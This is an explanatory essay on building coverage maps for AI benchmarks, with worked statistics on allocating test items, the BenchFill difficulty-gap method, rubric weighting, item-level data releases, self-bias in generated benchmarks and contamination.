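These figures describe the search results, not the whole collection. If the collection held exactly 20 good Go items and the tool found them all, Go would score 100%, the same as a language with 5,000. So a low figure can reveal a shortage, but a high one doesn't show deep coverage. The shortage of Go items is believable, since builders of coding benchmarks have long favoured Python. Diddee and colleagues didn't test whether the shortage matters. Python and Go programming have a lot in common, so a model's Python score might predict its Go score quite well.

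Diddee and colleagues did compare rankings in some other areas. For questions about the Hindu religion, they ranked eight models on a dedicated multiple-choice test and again on items the tool had retrieved. Some of the best models on the dedicated test came almost last on the retrieved items. Smaller samples give less stable rankings, so the researchers also checked how much the ranking changed when they used only part of the dedicated test. They attribute the reversal to differences in format and scoring.

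The reversal may also have occurred because the two sets of items test different things. One question in the dedicated test asks which gods are associated with a flying elephant. An item in the retrieved set asks the model to continue a how-to article on learning about ancient Hinduism, which requires little knowledge of the religion. The human raters found the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average, but an item like this covers Hinduism only in name. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that models' knowledge of Hinduism is unpredictable. It is better evidence that a general factor doesn't guarantee similar rankings, since a strong enough factor would have kept the order roughly the same even on loosely related tests.

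### Why close competitors are hard to rank

Like a reliability coefficient, a correlation depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose two tests correlate 0.9 across models ranging from tiny ones to the best available. A buyer looks only at the leading models, whose scores on one of the tests vary a quarter as much. In that group the correlation would be about 0.46, even though the relationship between the tests is the same, because most of the agreement in the full sample came from the easy comparisons between strong and weak models.

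*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows the same problem in real cybersecurity scores. A single component explains 95.25% of the variation in scores, yet two benchmarks on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities produced only weakly correlated rankings of the same ten models (τ = 0.29), and one model's rank differed by five places. For the two benchmarks on identifying attackers, τ was 0.24. The paired tests used different rules for extracting and scoring answers, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Still, someone who had seen only the 95.25% figure would have expected the tests in each pair to be interchangeable.

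Inferring one score from another is also less reliable for specialised models, because their makers have deliberately improved them in one area. Among 13 models in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the three with the least stable safety rankings had all received extra training on finance or medicine. One finance model's position varied by nine places depending on the benchmark and scoring method.

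Domain weights still matter when scores are correlated, because the mix of subjects within a test can change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built tests with different proportions of subjects and compared each model's ranks across them. In English, 53.3% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, although the overall shape of the leaderboard could stay the same.

Correlations are even less help in judging how well models perform in absolute terms. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on writing proofs than on numerical problems, the correlation between the two would be perfect. A buyer who tested only numerical problems could rank the models correctly on proofs, but would badly overestimate how well they all write them. Koyejo describes a ranking as a compass that can guide developers towards better models, and distinguishes it from a certificate that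 a system is ready for use. A regulator deciding whether a model knows enough to help someone make a weapon needs to know its absolute level of performance, and its rank is little help.

### How to show that a gap is harmless

To test whether a gap matters, evaluators have to fill it at least once. In the invented mathematics test, the two cells without items, writing proofs and finding errors, made up 30% of the domain. Suppose an evaluator writes items for both cells and gives them to a varied group of models, including specialised ones and several of similar overall strength. The evaluator uses some of these models to work out how the new scores relate to the old ones, then uses the old scores of the remaining models to predict their new ones.

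If every prediction is within five points, using predictions for the two cells changes the whole-domain score by at most 1.5 points, because the cells make up 30% of the domain. That error is too small to matter when comparing models that are ten points apart, so evaluators can probably leave those items out when testing future models. If the predictions fail for even a few models, the missing coverage still matters to users who might choose one of them. Model A in the four-cell example, which outscored a model that was better over the whole domain, is the kind of case to look for.

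An average error would not be enough, since it could hide a poorly predicted task like temporal sequences among many well-predicted ones like the penguin task. The evaluator also needs several hundred items per cell to check predictions to within five points, because the standard error of a score near 50% is five points with 100 items.

The result would also hold only for a time. If a developer starts training heavily on numerical problems and neglects proofs, the old relationship between the two scores will change, and scores on numerical problems alone won't reveal it. Periodically rerunning the proof items on a sample of new models would reveal the change. The calculation above also covers only the overall score, not rare but dangerous failures.

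## Using a coverage map to decide which items to add

If predictions fail for an untested cell, someone has to write items for it. Good items are expensive to write, so it helps to work out which cells to fill first and how many items each needs.

### From a claim to new items

The examples in these steps come from the invented mathematics test, whose 500 items all ask for numerical answers.

1. *State the claim.* "Good at mathematics" is too vague to map. "Can do the mathematics in a first-year university course" gives the mapmaker something to divide. The questions about definitions in *Measuring what Matters* are useful here, since its checklist is also meant for adapting existing benchmarks.
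2. *Divide the domain without looking at existing tests.* Someone who starts from the 500 items will probably end up with four tidy topics and never think of proof. A syllabus or a pile of marked coursework is a better starting point.
3. *Set the weights.* These depend on what the mapmaker values, so the reasons for them should be public. Equal coverage isn't the goal. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) recommends coverage that is explicit and suits the intended use.
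4. *Assign the items and check the assignment.* Two people sort the same sample independently, with extra items from the small cells. The search tool built by Diddee and colleagues can suggest items from other benchmarks in about five seconds, but someone still has to read them.
5. *Separate empty, thin and nominally filled cells.* A thin cell has too few items to measure a success rate. With 20 items the 95% interval can be as wide as ±22 points, and with 100 it is at most about ±10. A nominally filled cell has items on the right topic that don't test the skill, such as multiple-choice questions about who proved which theorem.
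6. *Rank the gaps* by weight, expected difference in performance, and cost.
7. *Write and review the items.* Besides checking the answers, a reviewer should sort each new item into a cell without knowing which cell the writer had in mind.
8. *Report results by cell*, with the number of items in each.
9. *Redraw the map.* Some new items will land in the wrong cell, and writing them may show that a cell needs splitting.

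Evaluators can rank untested cells by how much error each adds to the estimate for the whole domain. If that estimate is a model's weighted average over the tested cells, each untested cell adds an error equal to its weight multiplied by the difference between that average and the model's success rate in the cell. Suppose a few pilot items suggest that a model scores 40 points below its average at writing proofs, which has a weight of 0.20, and 10 points below at finding errors, which has a weight of 0.10. Leaving out proofs then inflates its score by 0.20 × 40 = 8 points, and leaving out error-finding inflates it by 0.10 × 10 = 1 point. Proofs should come first even if each proof item costs five times as much because a mathematician has to mark the answers.

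If the benchmark is mainly for comparing models, its makers should try the pilot items on several models and give priority to cells where the models' shortfalls differ.

### Repairing the four-cell benchmark

The benchmark that overrated model A had 700 items in cell 1, 300 in cell 2 and none in cells 3 and 4, although each cell was a quarter of the domain. Suppose its makers can add 200 more items.

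Adding the new items to cells 1 and 2 in the existing proportions leaves model A's expected score at 0.87 and the error at 0.27, but reduces the standard error from 0.011 to 0.010.

If they instead write 100 items for each empty cell and give the four cells equal weight, the expected score equals the target:

0.25 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.60

The variance of each cell's score is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the total is

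√[0.25² × (0.09/700 + 0.16/300 + 0.25/100 + 0.16/100)] ≈ 0.017

This is larger than before, because half the weight now rests on 200 items, but the 27-point error has gone.

The makers also have to change how they calculate the total. If they just count correct answers among all 1,200 items, they get

(700 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,200 = 940 / 1,200 ≈ 0.78

and about two thirds of the error remains.

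| Plan | Items in cells 1 to 4 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 700, 300, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 200 more in the filled cells | 840, 360, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 100 in each empty cell, pooled | 700, 300, 100, 100 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 100 in each empty cell, equal weights | 700, 300, 100, 100 | 0.60 | 0.725 |

Pooling also ranks the wrong model first. With equal weights, model B leads by 12.5 points, about five standard errors. If a benchmark has no explicit weights, adding items also changes how much each category counts, as when MedHELM's team added two exams to the benchmark's largest category.

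### How many items each cell needs

Statisticians have a standard rule for dividing a sample between groups. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, Neyman allocation makes each group's sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. On a coverage map, the domain weight takes the place of size:

nₖ ∝ wₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

The standard deviation is highest, at 0.5, when a model succeeds half the time, so cells where it gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong need fewer items.

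For model A, the standard deviations in cells 3 and 4 are 0.5 and 0.4, so the rule divides the 200 new items into 111 and 89. This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.0173 with 100 items each to 0.0172. Unequal weights make a bigger difference than unequal standard deviations. If cell 3 were 40% of the domain and cell 4 only 10%, the rule would give them 167 and 33 items, and the standard error would be 0.018 instead of the 0.021 from an even split.

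When items differ in cost, the makers should also divide each cell's share by the square root of its cost per item. If items for cell 4 cost four times as much as items for cell 3, the budget for 100 of each would instead buy 192 for cell 3 and 77 for cell 4. With equal domain weights, the standard error would then be about 0.016.

By the same rule, cell 2 needs no more items until cell 3 has 375 and cell 4 has 300. The standard error would then be 0.011, the same as the original benchmark's, but the estimate would be centered on the correct value.

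The ideal allocation depends on standard deviations that evaluators don't know until they have results, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. *ReLE* (2026), which describes a system for testing Chinese language models, estimates them by first running 5% of the items in each group. Small pilots are risky, however, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites severe failures when evaluators put sparse pilot results straight into the formula. For example, a model with an 80% success rate has a 33% chance of getting all five items right in a five-item pilot. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would give that cell no more items.

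The best allocation also differs between models. Model B is equally good in cells 3 and 4, so an even split is best for it. A public benchmark has to serve many models, so the simplest sensible policy is to divide new items among cells by weight and cost, with a minimum for every cell. This is usually only slightly worse than the best allocation for each model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), rules that ignored variance had about 91% of the squared error of simple random sampling, and a rule that estimated variance had 84%. All these methods choose among existing items, so they would not have detected that cells 3 and 4 were empty.

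### Filling gaps in difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, looked for gaps in difficulty instead of content, and released a program called BenchFill to fill them. They began by estimating the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks with the simplest item response model. Each language model has one ability, θ, and each item has one difficulty, b:

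chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model two units more able succeeds 88% of the time. For most of the benchmarks, 12 open models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters attempted each item up to 32 times. Sun and colleagues then rescaled the difficulties so that each benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest is at 1.

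Their gap measure is the largest distance between neighbouring items on this scale. For AIME24, the 30 AIME problems from 2024, it is 0.179, so nearly a fifth of the difficulty range contains no problems from the test. Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap of at least 0.10. Small tests are bound to have gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 items, also has one of 0.165.

Sun and colleagues prove that such a gap can hide a model's improvement. Suppose training improves the model only on items within a certain band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the largest gap, it may contain no items, and then no statistical test can detect the improvement better than chance, even with unlimited reruns. A wider band must contain at least one item, so enough reruns will reveal the improvement.

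BenchFill fills a gap by aiming for an item at its midpoint. In each round, it picks four existing items of similar difficulty, and the language model MiniMax-M2.7 writes four variants of each. GPT-5.4 removes variants with wrong answers. The same models used for the original estimates attempt the rest, which places the variants on the original scale. The variants closest to the midpoint are used as source items for the next round, for up to eight rounds. At least three human experts then check the selected item. They accepted all 24 items produced for the eight benchmarks in the main experiment, although with so few items the true rate of faulty ones could still be as high as 12%.

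Sun and colleagues also released longer versions of four mathematics tests, discarding low-quality or incorrect items after manual review. The last column of the table comes from the main experiment, which added only three items to each test.

| Test | Original items | Items after filling | Largest original gap | Cut in the three largest gaps from three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 40 | 80 | 0.217 | 35% |
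| AIME24 | 30 | 50 | 0.179 | 36% |
| AIME25 | 30 | 52 | 0.158 | 38% |
| AIME26 | 30 | 53 | 0.119 | 33% |

BenchFill reduced the gaps by an average of 32.7% across all eight benchmarks. Three perfectly placed items would have reduced them by 35.1%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced them by 17.5%. Because BenchFill chooses items to shrink these gaps, the result mainly shows that its search works.

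A further experiment tested whether the new items reveal improvements that the original tests miss. For each AIME test, Sun and colleagues trained one model further to improve it around a gap, and tested it before and after with 32 tries per problem. Adding one BenchFill problem made the improvement statistically detectable in all three cases. It was not detectable in any case with the original test alone or with one problem added from the simpler method.

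The published averages make it possible to work out how much each model improved on the added problem alone.

| Test and model | Gain on the 30 original problems | Gain on the added problem |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24, Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.1 points | 72 points |
| AIME25, phi-4 | 1.0 points | 84 points |
| AIME26, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 points | 100 points |

Llama went from failing the added problem on all 32 tries to solving it on all 32, but on the original problems it gained only two correct answers in 960 tries. This is hard to explain with the response model, because a large rise in ability should also have improved Llama's results on other problems it had been failing. The training probably taught it something specific to the added problem or ones like it. The experiment therefore shows that a test can miss an improvement if it has no problem of the relevant kind, but it doesn't show that difficulty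 defines that kind. Testing the trained models on other new problems of equal difficulty from different topics would help settle this.

### What even difficulty can repair

If a model's chance of success depended only on an item's difficulty, a hard proof and an equally hard counting problem would be interchangeable, and filling the difficulty gaps would also fix content coverage. If success also depends on the cell, new items from cells 1 and 2 provide no information about cells 3 and 4, however evenly their difficulties are spread. Harder items in cells 1 and 2 might happen to lower model A's score from 0.87 to its target of 0.60, but they would probably also lower model B's score, which was only 4.5 points too high.

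BenchFill is designed to preserve the format and style of the original items. One problem asks how many white rooks fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with six black ones, under certain rules about which rooks attack each other. The new version has a 9 × 9 board and seven black rooks. Its difficulty is 0.886, against a target of 0.885, but it belongs in the same cell of a content map as the original. With the added items, AIME24 has 50 problems, but still none that require a proof.

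Sun and colleagues tried response models with two or three abilities on 15 of the smaller benchmarks. Of the 30 attempts, 28 failed a standard check that repeated runs of the fitting procedure agree. That is a good reason not to use those estimates, but it isn't evidence that one ability is enough, because twelve AI models may be too few to tell several abilities apart.

Spreading item difficulties evenly does improve precision. In the one-ability model, each answer adds p(1 − p) to the information about a model's ability, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. An item that matches the model's ability adds 0.25, while an item three units too easy adds only 0.045. If 30 problems gave a total of 3 for some model, its standard error would be 0.58. Twenty more problems at its level would add 5 and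 reduce the standard error to 0.35. An even spread therefore helps a test measure weak and strong models about equally well. But BenchFill works only between the easiest and hardest existing items, so it adds little information about a model that already solves the hardest one.

Under the same response model, gaps are also less serious than in the theorem's worst case, because an improvement shows up on neighbouring items too. If AIME24's difficulties spanned six units and a model in the middle of the largest gap improved slightly, the items at the edges of that gap would show about 93% of the improvement.

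Another experiment by Sun and colleagues provides the best evidence that difficulty matters. They removed items from eight mathematics tests to make the difficulties more even, then compared each test's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven tests. Agreement improved for five tests and stayed the same for three, and the average correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Removing items at random made almost no difference on average. So uneven difficulty probably distorts some rankings, at least among tests that mostly ask for a final answer.

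A sensible approach is to divide the domain by content first, then vary the difficulty of the items within each cell. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) starts from content, crossing the practices in a field's guidelines with Bloom's levels of thinking, which run from recalling facts to creating something new, and generating questions for the combinations. BenchFill could then add easier and harder versions where a cell needs them.

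### Grading how central a criterion is

Proofs and other open-ended answers need a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A badly weighted rubric can make a cell in the coverage map look full when it isn't. If a proof item gives 60 of its 100 points for the correct conclusion and a tidy layout, a model can score 60% without a valid argument.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) grades each rubric criterion as core, adjacent, background, general or irrelevant. For an audit of emergency heart care, a criterion that checks whether the crew recorded an electrocardiogram in time is core, while criteria about the report's structure and prose are general. People building a coverage map could adapt these levels to decide whether an item belongs in a cell, by requiring that core criteria carry most of the item's points.

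Aich and colleagues also use a measure that Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the content validity ratio is

(essential votes − N/2) / (N/2)

With five experts, the ratio is 1 if all five call the criterion essential, 0.6 if four do, and −0.2 if two do. Aich and colleagues compared these ratios with the points in expert-written rubrics for GDPval and Terminal-Bench. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score this way, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points.

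That finding is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5 played all five experts on each panel, and chance may also explain much of it. The average correlation between points and ratios was only about 0.2, and with a dozen criteria per rubric, each rubric's correlation would have a standard error of about 0.3. Even if every rubric had a true correlation of 0.2, about 12 of the 48 measured correlations would be negative. A benchmark builder should therefore have human specialists look at a suspicious rubric before changing it.

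When Aich and colleagues merged several rubric criteria into one, the rubric got worse but its average relevance score went up, because a broad criterion relates to more of the task. A coverage map can mislead in the same way if one broad item can count towards many cells.

### Why maps need item-level data

Outsiders can't check a map or change its weights if a developer publishes only a total score. Nobody could work out from the pooled score of 0.78 that model A succeeds 20% of the time in cell 4. Publishing scores by cell would let readers apply other weights, and publishing results for each item would also let them redraw the cells.

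*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing items, test conditions, responses and scores should be normal practice. To show that this is feasible, it introduces OpenEval, which contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

Item-level data can reveal that a label is wrong. One set of puzzles in bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, tests simple deduction with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Scores apparently depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, which would not be visible on a map that labeled all these items "deduction".

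The data can also help in choosing better cells for the map. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main differences between models matched kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall, more closely than school subjects. GPT-5 suggested names for these kinds of thinking and the researchers revised them, so the names are tentative. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that dividing a test by subject is enough.

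Another problem with some MMLU items is that models with higher overall scores do no better on them, or even do worse. These items may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. If several are in the same cell, that cell may have less coverage than its item count suggests.

Releasing the data takes extra work, but developers already have the responses, so most of the work is converting and checking files. The more serious objection is that publishing items makes it easier to train models on them. The paper suggests withholding some items, restricting access to verified users or delaying release.

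### Generated items and leaked cells

A language model may write items that leave out whatever it is bad at. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages with little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts into English, and each graded all the translations of the texts it had written. On average, every model ranked itself first. When separate software did the grading, the models still had an advantage on their own texts, but a smaller one. The instructions had asked for varied topics and styles, and selecting more varied texts afterwards only partly reduced the bias. *Silencer* (2025) also found self-bias in generated benchmarks and attributes it to several causes.

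BenchFill avoids the most direct form of this problem, since MiniMax-M2.7 isn't one of the 12 models that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty. But GPT-5.4 may reject a sound problem because its own answer is wrong, and those are the problems most likely to expose its weaknesses. BenchFill also needs an existing item to rewrite, which an empty cell doesn't have. People should write the first items for such a cell, and several different models can then produce variants.

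Publishing a map could also encourage developers to train for its cells, even if the items are withheld. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half it trained on and the half it hadn't seen, but not on a related test of detective puzzles. That comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles, but on a coding benchmark and a logic benchmark, scores on unseen items also rose while scores on related tests generally didn't. When the reworded items were as rare as in real training data, about four in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

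This is a difficulty for BenchFill because its new problems are variants of public ones. A model that has learned the 8 × 8 rook problem has an advantage on the 9 × 9 version.

It is less clear how much developers exploit particular tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence of this in models' scores across many benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some scores dropped sharply after small changes to familiar tasks, and that the training data of base models contained test sets.

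A benchmark's makers can publish the cells, weights and item counts while keeping most items private. They should also ask new writers to produce new items for each cell from time to time. If a model trained for a proof-writing cell has learned to write proofs, it will do well on the new items too, and the training has done no harm.

### Cells that resist scoring

Some skills have no reliable automatic scoring method. Builders could have a language model judge them, but *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues that evaluators who can't verify a capability should say so and "not substitute a judge and call it measured".

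On a coverage map, this means reporting a range. If nobody could score cell 4, the other three cells would contribute 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.55 to model A's total, so its score for the whole domain could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80. A small amount of human marking would narrow this range considerably. If specialists marked 30 answers in cell 4 and cell 3 had 100 items, the standard error of the total would be 0.023, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points.

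### Categories nobody thought of

A coverage map can show that a category has no test items only if the category is on the map. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of concepts, to look for missing categories automatically. It checks which concepts ten benchmarks activated and reports 314 that were missing from all ten, including some legal concepts and some about how an assistant should handle its own instructions and role-playing.

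This method can reveal concepts the benchmarks left out, but only if they are in the tool's dictionary. Many missing concepts also don't matter. A language model judged that at most 34.5% of the concepts in one dictionary were relevant to any given benchmark. The method is better at finding missing topics than missing tasks, since a question about a famous proof may activate the same concepts as a request to write a proof.

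Benchmark designers can estimate how much their coverage map misses by sampling real requests and trying to sort them into the existing cells. If 20 out of 400 random requests fit nowhere, about 5% of current use is missing from the map, and designers can use those 20 requests to decide which cells to add. If all 300 requests in a random sample fit, the missing share is probably below 1%. Both estimates cover only what people currently ask for, so they leave out tasks that users have given up on because models do them badly. The sample can also miss rare requests that could do great harm.
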